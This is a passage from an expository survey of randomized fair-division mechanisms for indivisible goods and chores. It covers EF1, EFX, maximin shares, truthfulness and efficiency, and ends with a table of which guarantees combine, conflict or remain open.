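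Bu and Tao proved that for two agents, such a lottery can make every outcome EF1. With the four goods in the first example, a coin toss can decide who gets *a* and *c* and who gets *b* and *d*. Both outcomes are EF1. Alice expects 11 and Bob expects 10, which is exactly half of each agent's total, while greedy picking would give them 11.5 and 14.5. The lottery prevents manipulation by giving both agents the same chance of getting each good whatever their tastes, so it misses gains that both could make from their differences in taste.

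With three agents, giving each an equal chance of every good is sometimes incompatible with EF1. Bu and Tao therefore designed a truthful lottery with unequal chances, in which any envy disappears after adding one good to the envious agent's bundle and removing one from the envied agent's. For *n* agents, their general guarantee allows (*n* − 1)² additions and *n* − 1 removals. With ten agents, that means 81 additions and 9 removals, so the guarantee is weak unless there are hundreds of goods. Another of their lotteries is Prop1 and gives each agent at least 1/*n* of her MMS in every outcome. Babaioff, Feige and Manaker Morag proved that equal chances cannot guarantee a higher fraction in general.

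The lotteries with the strongest fairness guarantees don't meet even this weaker standard of honesty. The eating procedure can reward a false ranking. To guarantee half of the TPS, Babaioff and colleagues assume that the organiser knows everyone's values. That assumption may be workable for a family that has already discussed what each member wants, but not for a university with 900 students.

### Simple values and chores

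If each agent values all the goods she wants equally and the others not at all, a deterministic rule can be both truthful and fair. Sun and Chen credit Halpern and co-authors with showing that the maximum Nash welfare rule, with suitable tie-breaking, is then EF1 and Pareto-optimal, and that even a group of agents cannot gain by lying together. An agent has little reason to claim a good she doesn't want, because she may receive it, and her welfare would then be overestimated.

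Bu and Tao extended this to goods that each agent values at one of two numbers, such as 5 and 2, using a lottery that is truthful in expectation. With three possible values, no lottery can be truthful in expectation and Pareto-optimal while keeping envy within any fixed number of goods, even with only two agents.

For chores, Sun and Chen found that no fixed rule can be truthful, Pareto-optimal and approximately *equitable*, even when each agent's cost for each chore is either 0 or 1. Equitable means that all agents bear the same cost by their own valuations. They also constructed a lottery for a more general case, in which each chore has its own cost and each agent either bears that cost in full or doesn't mind the chore at all. This lottery is fair and efficient both ex-ante and ex-post, and it is truthful in expectation, even against groups that misreport together.

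A simple procedure handles such costs. The organiser first gives each chore to an agent who doesn't mind it, if there is one. Everyone agrees on the cost of the remaining chores, so the organiser can split them into bundles by round robin and hand the bundles out at random. An agent who pretends not to mind a chore may have to do it. If she pretends to mind one, she gains nothing, because her chance of getting each of the other chores stays the same.

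This depends on each chore having only one possible nonzero cost. If a chore can have two, Sun and Chen show that no procedure can always provide the same fairness and efficiency, even if all agents are honest. They also give a lottery for mixtures of goods and chores that is truthful in expectation and has guarantees of both kinds, but only for two agents.

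## Which guarantees cannot be had together?

Even with equal entitlements, no lottery can always combine fair chances, fair outcomes and full economic efficiency. The strictest test of fair chances can also conflict with the strictest test of fair outcomes. If a set of guarantees conflicts, any stronger versions of them conflict too, so the most informative examples use the weakest guarantees that conflict.

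Full efficiency here means *fractional Pareto optimality* (fPO): no allocation, even one that splits goods into fractions, makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Ordinary Pareto optimality (PO) considers only allocations of whole goods. Freeman and colleagues show that if a lottery is fPO ex-ante, each of its outcomes is fPO too. If an outcome were not fPO, replacing it with a better fractional allocation would raise somebody's expected value without lowering anyone else's, so the lottery would not be fPO ex-ante.

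### A conflict with two agents and two goods

Freeman and colleagues prove that ex-ante proportionality can conflict with outcomes that are both EF1 and fPO. Their proof uses an example in which Alice values goods *x* and *y* at 1 and 2, and Bob values them at 1 and 3.

1. EF1 requires each agent to get one good. If one agent had both, removing a single good would not end the other's envy.
2. If Alice gets *y* and Bob gets *x*, she can trade half of *y* for *x*. Her bundle is still worth 2 to her, while Bob's value rises from 1 to 1.5. This outcome is therefore not fPO.
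3. The only outcome left gives Alice *x*, which is worth 1 to her. Her proportional share is 1.5.

Babaioff and colleagues point out that replacing EF1 with any positive fraction of the MMS does not help, because each agent would still need one good.

A lottery over fPO outcomes can be proportional here only if Alice gets both goods at least a quarter of the time. Freeman and colleagues build such a lottery from the fractional allocation with the largest product of values. Here, that allocation gives Alice all of *x* and a quarter of *y*, so Bob gets nothing one time in four. In general, their lottery is envy-free and fPO ex-ante, and its outcomes are Prop1. Any envy in an outcome also disappears if we remove one good from the envied bundle and add one to the envious agent's.

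If the outcomes need only be PO, tossing a coin for *y* and giving the loser *x* works. No exchange of whole goods would then help one agent without hurting the other.

### Efficient chances can leave someone with very little

It is also impossible to guarantee both ex-ante efficiency and a constant fraction of the MMS ex-post. Babaioff and colleagues prove this with the earlier example of ten agents, nine large goods worth 10 each and ten small ones. Suppose each agent values a different small good at 1.09 and the other nine at 0.99 each, so her MMS is 10.

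Some agents must go without a large good. In every fPO outcome, at least one of them gets no more than 1.09.

1. Suppose instead that each of them gets more than 1.09. Each then has at least two small goods.
2. If one of these agents has a small good that is the favourite of someone with a large good, the two can trade it for a tenth of the large good, which both value at 1. The first agent gains 0.01 and the second gains 0.09, so the outcome was not fPO.
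3. The agents without large goods must therefore hold only their own and one another's favourites. If there are *k* of them, they have at most *k* small goods between them, but they need at least 2*k*.

Some agent therefore gets at most 11% of her MMS. With *n* agents, this limit is barely more than 1/*n*. This holds for every outcome of every lottery that is fPO ex-ante, whether or not the lottery is proportional.

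If one agent has all the small goods and makes the trade in step 2 with each of the other nine, everyone's value rises only from 10 to 10.09, a gain of less than 1%. But large goods can't be divided into tenths, and drawing lots for them leaves somebody with almost nothing. A group in this position would do better to accept the slight inefficiency. It can still have outcomes that are PO and give every agent at least half of her MMS.

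### The cost in total value

Fairness can also make the sum of the agents' values much smaller than the largest possible sum. Babaioff and colleagues give an example, illustrated here with 100 agents and 100 goods. Ten specialists each value a different set of ten goods at 10 per good and all other goods at 0. The other 90 agents value every good at 1. All 100 agents therefore value the whole collection at 100.

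Giving the specialists everything they want produces a total value of 1,000. But each of the other 90 agents has a TPS of 1, so guaranteeing each of them any positive fraction of it takes at least 90 goods. The remaining ten goods are worth at most 100 to the specialists, so the total is at most 190. With *n* agents, the total falls from *n*√*n* to less than 2*n*, a loss by a factor of order √*n*.

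Fair chances alone are enough to cause this loss, because any proportional lottery must give each of the 90 agents at least one good in expectation, which again limits the expected total to 190. The larger total is also a poor standard of fairness, since reaching it leaves 90 of the 100 agents with nothing.

Babaioff and colleagues suggest aiming instead for a large geometric mean of the agents' expected values (the *n*-th root of their product). When there are as many goods as agents, they can secure a constant fraction of the largest possible geometric mean, along with proportionality ex-ante and the full TPS ex-post. Their paper leaves the general case open.

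### EFX and efficiency

EFX can conflict with Pareto optimality even without a requirement of fair chances. In an example by Plaut and Roughgarden, two agents both value good *a* at 2. Only Alice wants *b* and only Bob wants *c*, each worth 1. If Alice gets *a* and *b*, Bob still envies her after *b* is removed, so EFX requires that whoever gets *a* gets nothing else. The other agent then gets both *b* and *c*, and giving the one they don't want to the agent with *a* would make that agent better off and nobody worse off.

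The conflict disappears in this example if EFX ignores goods that the envious agent considers worthless. *Pareto Inefficiency of EFX* shows that the conflict can also arise when every agent values every good, using an example with four agents and eight goods. Each agent values each of the two large goods at 6 or 7 and the six smaller goods at 11 in total. If a large good shared a bundle with anything else, the smaller goods would be worth too little to satisfy the other agents, so EFX requires each large good to be in a bundle by itself.

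In one EFX outcome, the agents' values are 7, 7, 8 and 6. Three of them can trade to reach values of 7, 8, 8 and 6, but this puts a large good in the same bundle as a small one and breaks EFX. The paper proves that every EFX outcome in the example allows an improvement of this kind. With nine goods, similar examples rule out combining PO with any fraction of EFX above 2/3.

### Rankings and EFX

The eating lottery is SD-envy-free (envy-free for all additive valuations that fit the rankings), and its outcomes are EF1. Kavitha and colleagues prove that some instances have no SD-envy-free lottery whose outcomes are all EFX. Their example uses lexicographic valuations, where each good is worth more than all lower-ranked goods together. Under these valuations, an allocation is EFX exactly when every envied agent has a single good, because removing any other good she had would leave the one that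 causes the envy.

Suppose Alice ranks four goods *a*, *c*, *d*, *b*; Bob ranks them *a*, *b*, *d*, *c*; and Carol ranks them *b*, *c*, *d*, *a*. Only four allocations are EFX.

| Outcome | Alice | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a* | *b* | *c*, *d* |
| 2 | *a* | *c*, *d* | *b* |
| 3 | *c* | *a* | *b*, *d* |
| 4 | *c*, *d* | *a* | *b* |

No lottery over these outcomes is SD-envy-free.

1. Bob gets exactly one of his three favourites (*a*, *b* and *d*) in every outcome. Carol also gets one of them in outcomes 1, 2 and 4, but she gets two in outcome 3. Outcome 3 must therefore have probability zero.
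2. Alice and Bob both like *a* best, so each must get it half the time. Bob now gets it only in outcome 4, which must have probability 1/2.
3. Alice then expects 1.5 goods. But SD-envy-freeness also requires everyone to expect the same number of goods, which is 4/3.

The last step depends on valuations that these agents do not have. If their valuations are lexicographic, nobody is envious ex-ante when outcomes 1 and 2 each have probability 1/4 and outcome 4 has probability 1/2. Bob, for example, expects fewer goods than Alice, but he does not envy her because he values *b* more than *c* and *d* together. The example therefore does not rule out ordinary ex-ante envy-freeness, and Kavitha and colleagues leave open whether it is always compatible with EFX for lexicographic valuations.

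### How close lotteries can get

A random order alone gives approximate fairness in expectation. Suppose agents with lexicographic valuations each pick one good in random order, and the last agent also takes everything left over. Every outcome is EFX and PO, because nobody envies the last agent. Kavitha and colleagues prove that each agent's expected value is at least half the value she assigns to any other agent's expected bundle, and that the procedure cannot guarantee a fraction above 3/4. In their example with six agents, one agent's expected value is about 0.6, while she values another agent's expected bundle at 0.8.

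Stopping the eating procedure early, as described before, raises the fraction to 1 − 2/(*n* + 1). For small groups, Kavitha and colleagues achieve a higher fraction by letting the agents eat for a full unit of time and then drawing one good for each. Suppose *k* agents receive a good that someone was eating when the time ended. One of these *k* agents, chosen at random, also gets all the leftovers. Nobody envies her, because the others like their own goods at least as much as anything still available at the end.

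With *k* = 1 the lottery is envy-free ex-ante, and otherwise the fraction is at least 3*k*/(3*k* + 1). This is at least 9/10 when *k* is 3 or more, but only 6/7 when *k* = 2. For *k* = 2, Kavitha and colleagues use a different draw, in which an agent is less likely to receive a last-eaten good if another agent does, and this also achieves 9/10. All outcomes remain EFX and PO. The early-stopping method gives the better guarantee from 20 agents on, so the loss of ex-ante fairness is at most a tenth.

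Bu and colleagues proved that when every agent values every good at one of the same two numbers, such as 2 and 5, there is a lottery that is envy-free ex-ante and whose outcomes are all EFX and fPO. The two numbers must be the same for everyone. In this section's first example, Alice's values were 1 and 2 and Bob's were 1 and 3, and that difference was enough to make proportionality, EF1 and fPO incompatible.

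### When goods are worth more together

Under general valuations, more goods are never worse, but goods may be worth much more together. Feldman and colleagues proved that, for these valuations, no constant fraction of ex-ante envy-freeness is always compatible with any constant fraction of ex-post EFX. An example with two agents and three goods is enough to show why.

Suppose Alice values *a* at 1, while *b* and *c* are worth nothing to her separately but 100 together. Bob values *b* at 1, while *a* and *c* are worth nothing to him separately but 100 together. No other combination adds any value.

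1. If Bob has *a* together with another good, Alice has a bundle worth nothing to her. She would still value *a* at 1 after the other good was gone, so the outcome fails even the weakest version of EFX. The same holds for Bob if Alice has *b* together with another good.
2. If Bob has only *a*, Alice has *b* and *c*, which step 1 rules out. If Alice has only *b*, Bob has *a* and *c*, which it also rules out. So Alice must get *a* and Bob must get *b*.
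3. Whoever gets *c* has a bundle that the other agent values at 100. Both agents always value their own bundles at 1.

One of them gets *c* at least half the time, so the other values that agent's expected bundle at 50 or more and her own at 1. Replacing 100 with a larger number can make the ratio arbitrarily bad.

Akrami and colleagues found that, with three agents, no positive fraction of EFX is always achievable for such valuations, even in a single allocation. EFX depends only on which of two bundles an agent prefers, so raising all the values in a counterexample to a high power makes every failure large. Subadditive valuations rule out this kind of synergy, and half of EFX is always achievable for them. *Counterexamples to EFX for Submodular and Subadditive Valuations* (2026) proves that no fraction above 0.891 is always achievable.

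### Would a smaller spread deliver both guarantees?

Babaioff and Grofman prove that when all agents have the same valuation and every good has a positive value, every outcome of the proportional lottery with the smallest total variance is EFX.

Each agent's expected value is then the proportional share, so the total variance is the expected sum of squared distances between the bundles' values and that share. Every outcome must minimize this sum, because the group could otherwise lower the variance by taking an allocation with a smaller sum and rotating its bundles among the agents. Now suppose an outcome is not EFX. Then removing some good *g* from a bundle worth *H* still leaves it worth more than the least valuable bundle, worth *L*. Moving *g* to the least valuable bundle brings both values strictly between *L* and *H* without changing their total. This reduces the sum of squared distances,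 which contradicts its being minimal.

Even here, a small variance does not guarantee the full MMS. In Babaioff and Grofman's example, three agents all value six goods at 825, 552, 528, 384, 360 and 351. The most even allocation by squared distance has bundles worth 1,095, 1,080 and 825. The MMS split has bundles worth 1,176, 912 and 912, so each agent's MMS is 912, and the agent who gets the 825 bundle in the most even allocation receives only about 90% of her MMS.

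With different valuations, the method can give an agent nothing, as the opening example with two goods showed. Babaioff and Grofman also tested other ways of measuring the spread. In their main example, Alice values two goods at 4 and 96, and Bob values them at 38 and 62. A fair coin toss for the better good always gives each agent one good. The alternative gives Alice the better good and Bob the other with probability 25/31, and gives Bob both with probability 6/31.

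| | Fair coin toss | Alternative lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's variance | 2,116 | 1,439 |
| Bob's variance | 144 | 600 |
| Total variance | 2,260 | 2,039 |
| Difference between the two | 1,972 | 839 |

The alternative has a smaller total, maximum and difference, yet it leaves Alice with nothing 19% of the time. It scores well because most of the probability is on one outcome and a rare large win brings Bob's average up to 50. Minimising the sum of the standard deviations fails in another example. These measures don't distinguish a shortfall from a surplus, so they don't protect the agent who ends up with the empty bundle.

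### What is still undecided

The most prominent open question is whether there is always a lottery that is proportional ex ante and whose outcomes are all both EF1 and PO. Freeman and colleagues raised it in 2020, and Aziz and colleagues still listed it as open in 2026, along with the version that requires ex-ante envy-freeness.

For two agents, these guarantees are compatible. Cut-and-choose with a random cutter gives each agent her full MMS in every outcome and at least half of her total value in expectation. If an outcome is not PO, the group can replace it with a PO allocation that leaves neither agent worse off. Both agents still have their MMS, which for two agents implies EF1 by the same argument that makes cut-and-choose outcomes EFX.

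This repair can fail with three or more agents, because an improvement for one agent may make another envy her bundle more. Randomising over the results of the maximum Nash welfare rule, the best-known source of EF1 and PO allocations, can also fail. In the first example of this section, that rule always gives Alice the good worth 1. The three properties are compatible for lexicographic valuations, where the eating lottery has all three, and for the two-valued case. If goods have diminishing returns, the properties can be incompatible even for two agents, since *Approximate Envy-Freeness and Pareto Optimality Beyond Additivity* (2026) gives an example with no allocation that is both EF1 and PO.

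Two agents can also ask for equal expected values, each measured by the agent's own valuation. *Simultaneous Envy and Equitability Guarantees* (2026) shows that this can be combined with ex-ante envy-freeness and EF1 outcomes if both agents value the whole collection equally. In this combination, EF1 cannot always be strengthened to EFX.

For larger groups, it is not even certain that EFX allocations exist. Quanta Magazine's *With a Counterexample, Mathematicians Show That It’s an Unfair World* (2026) reported in December that EFX cannot always be achieved, but the counterexamples of Akrami and colleagues rely on non-additive valuations. For additive valuations and four or more agents, *Pareto Inefficiency of EFX* still described the question as open in October 2026. A month later, *Complete 0.6477-EFX Allocations in Strongly Polynomial Time* (2026) raised the fraction of EFX known to be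 achievable for any number of agents from about 0.618 to 0.6477. For chores with additive costs and four or more agents, *EFX for Additive Chores* (2026) constructs cases in which no allocation is EFX, so no lottery can guarantee it.

The table covers goods and equal entitlements. Valuations are additive unless noted otherwise, and a dash means there is no requirement on the chances.

| Before the draw | In every outcome | Setting | Status |
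|---|---|---|---|
| Envy-free | EF1 | Any number of agents | Combine |
| Proportional | Half of the TPS, PO | Any number of agents | Combine |
| Envy-free, fPO | Prop1 | Any number of agents | Combine |
| Envy-free | EF1, full MMS, PO | Two agents | Combine |
| SD-envy-free | EF1, PO | Lexicographic valuations | Combine |
| At least 9/10 of envy-freeness | EFX, PO | Lexicographic valuations | Combine |
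| Envy-free | EFX, fPO | The same two values for all agents | Combine |
| Proportional | EF1, fPO | Two agents are enough | Conflict |
| fPO | Any constant fraction of the MMS | Growing number of agents | Conflict |
| Proportional | Any constant fraction of the largest total value | Growing number of agents | Conflict |
| – | EFX, PO | Four agents, all values positive | Conflict |
| SD-envy-free | EFX | Lexicographic valuations | Conflict |
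| Any constant fraction of envy-freeness | Any constant fraction of EFX | General valuations | Conflict |
| Proportional or envy-free | EF1, PO | Three or more agents | Open |
| Proportional | EF1, a constant fraction of the TPS | Any number of agents | Open |
| Envy-free | EFX | Lexicographic valuations | Open |
| – | EFX | Four or more agents | Open |
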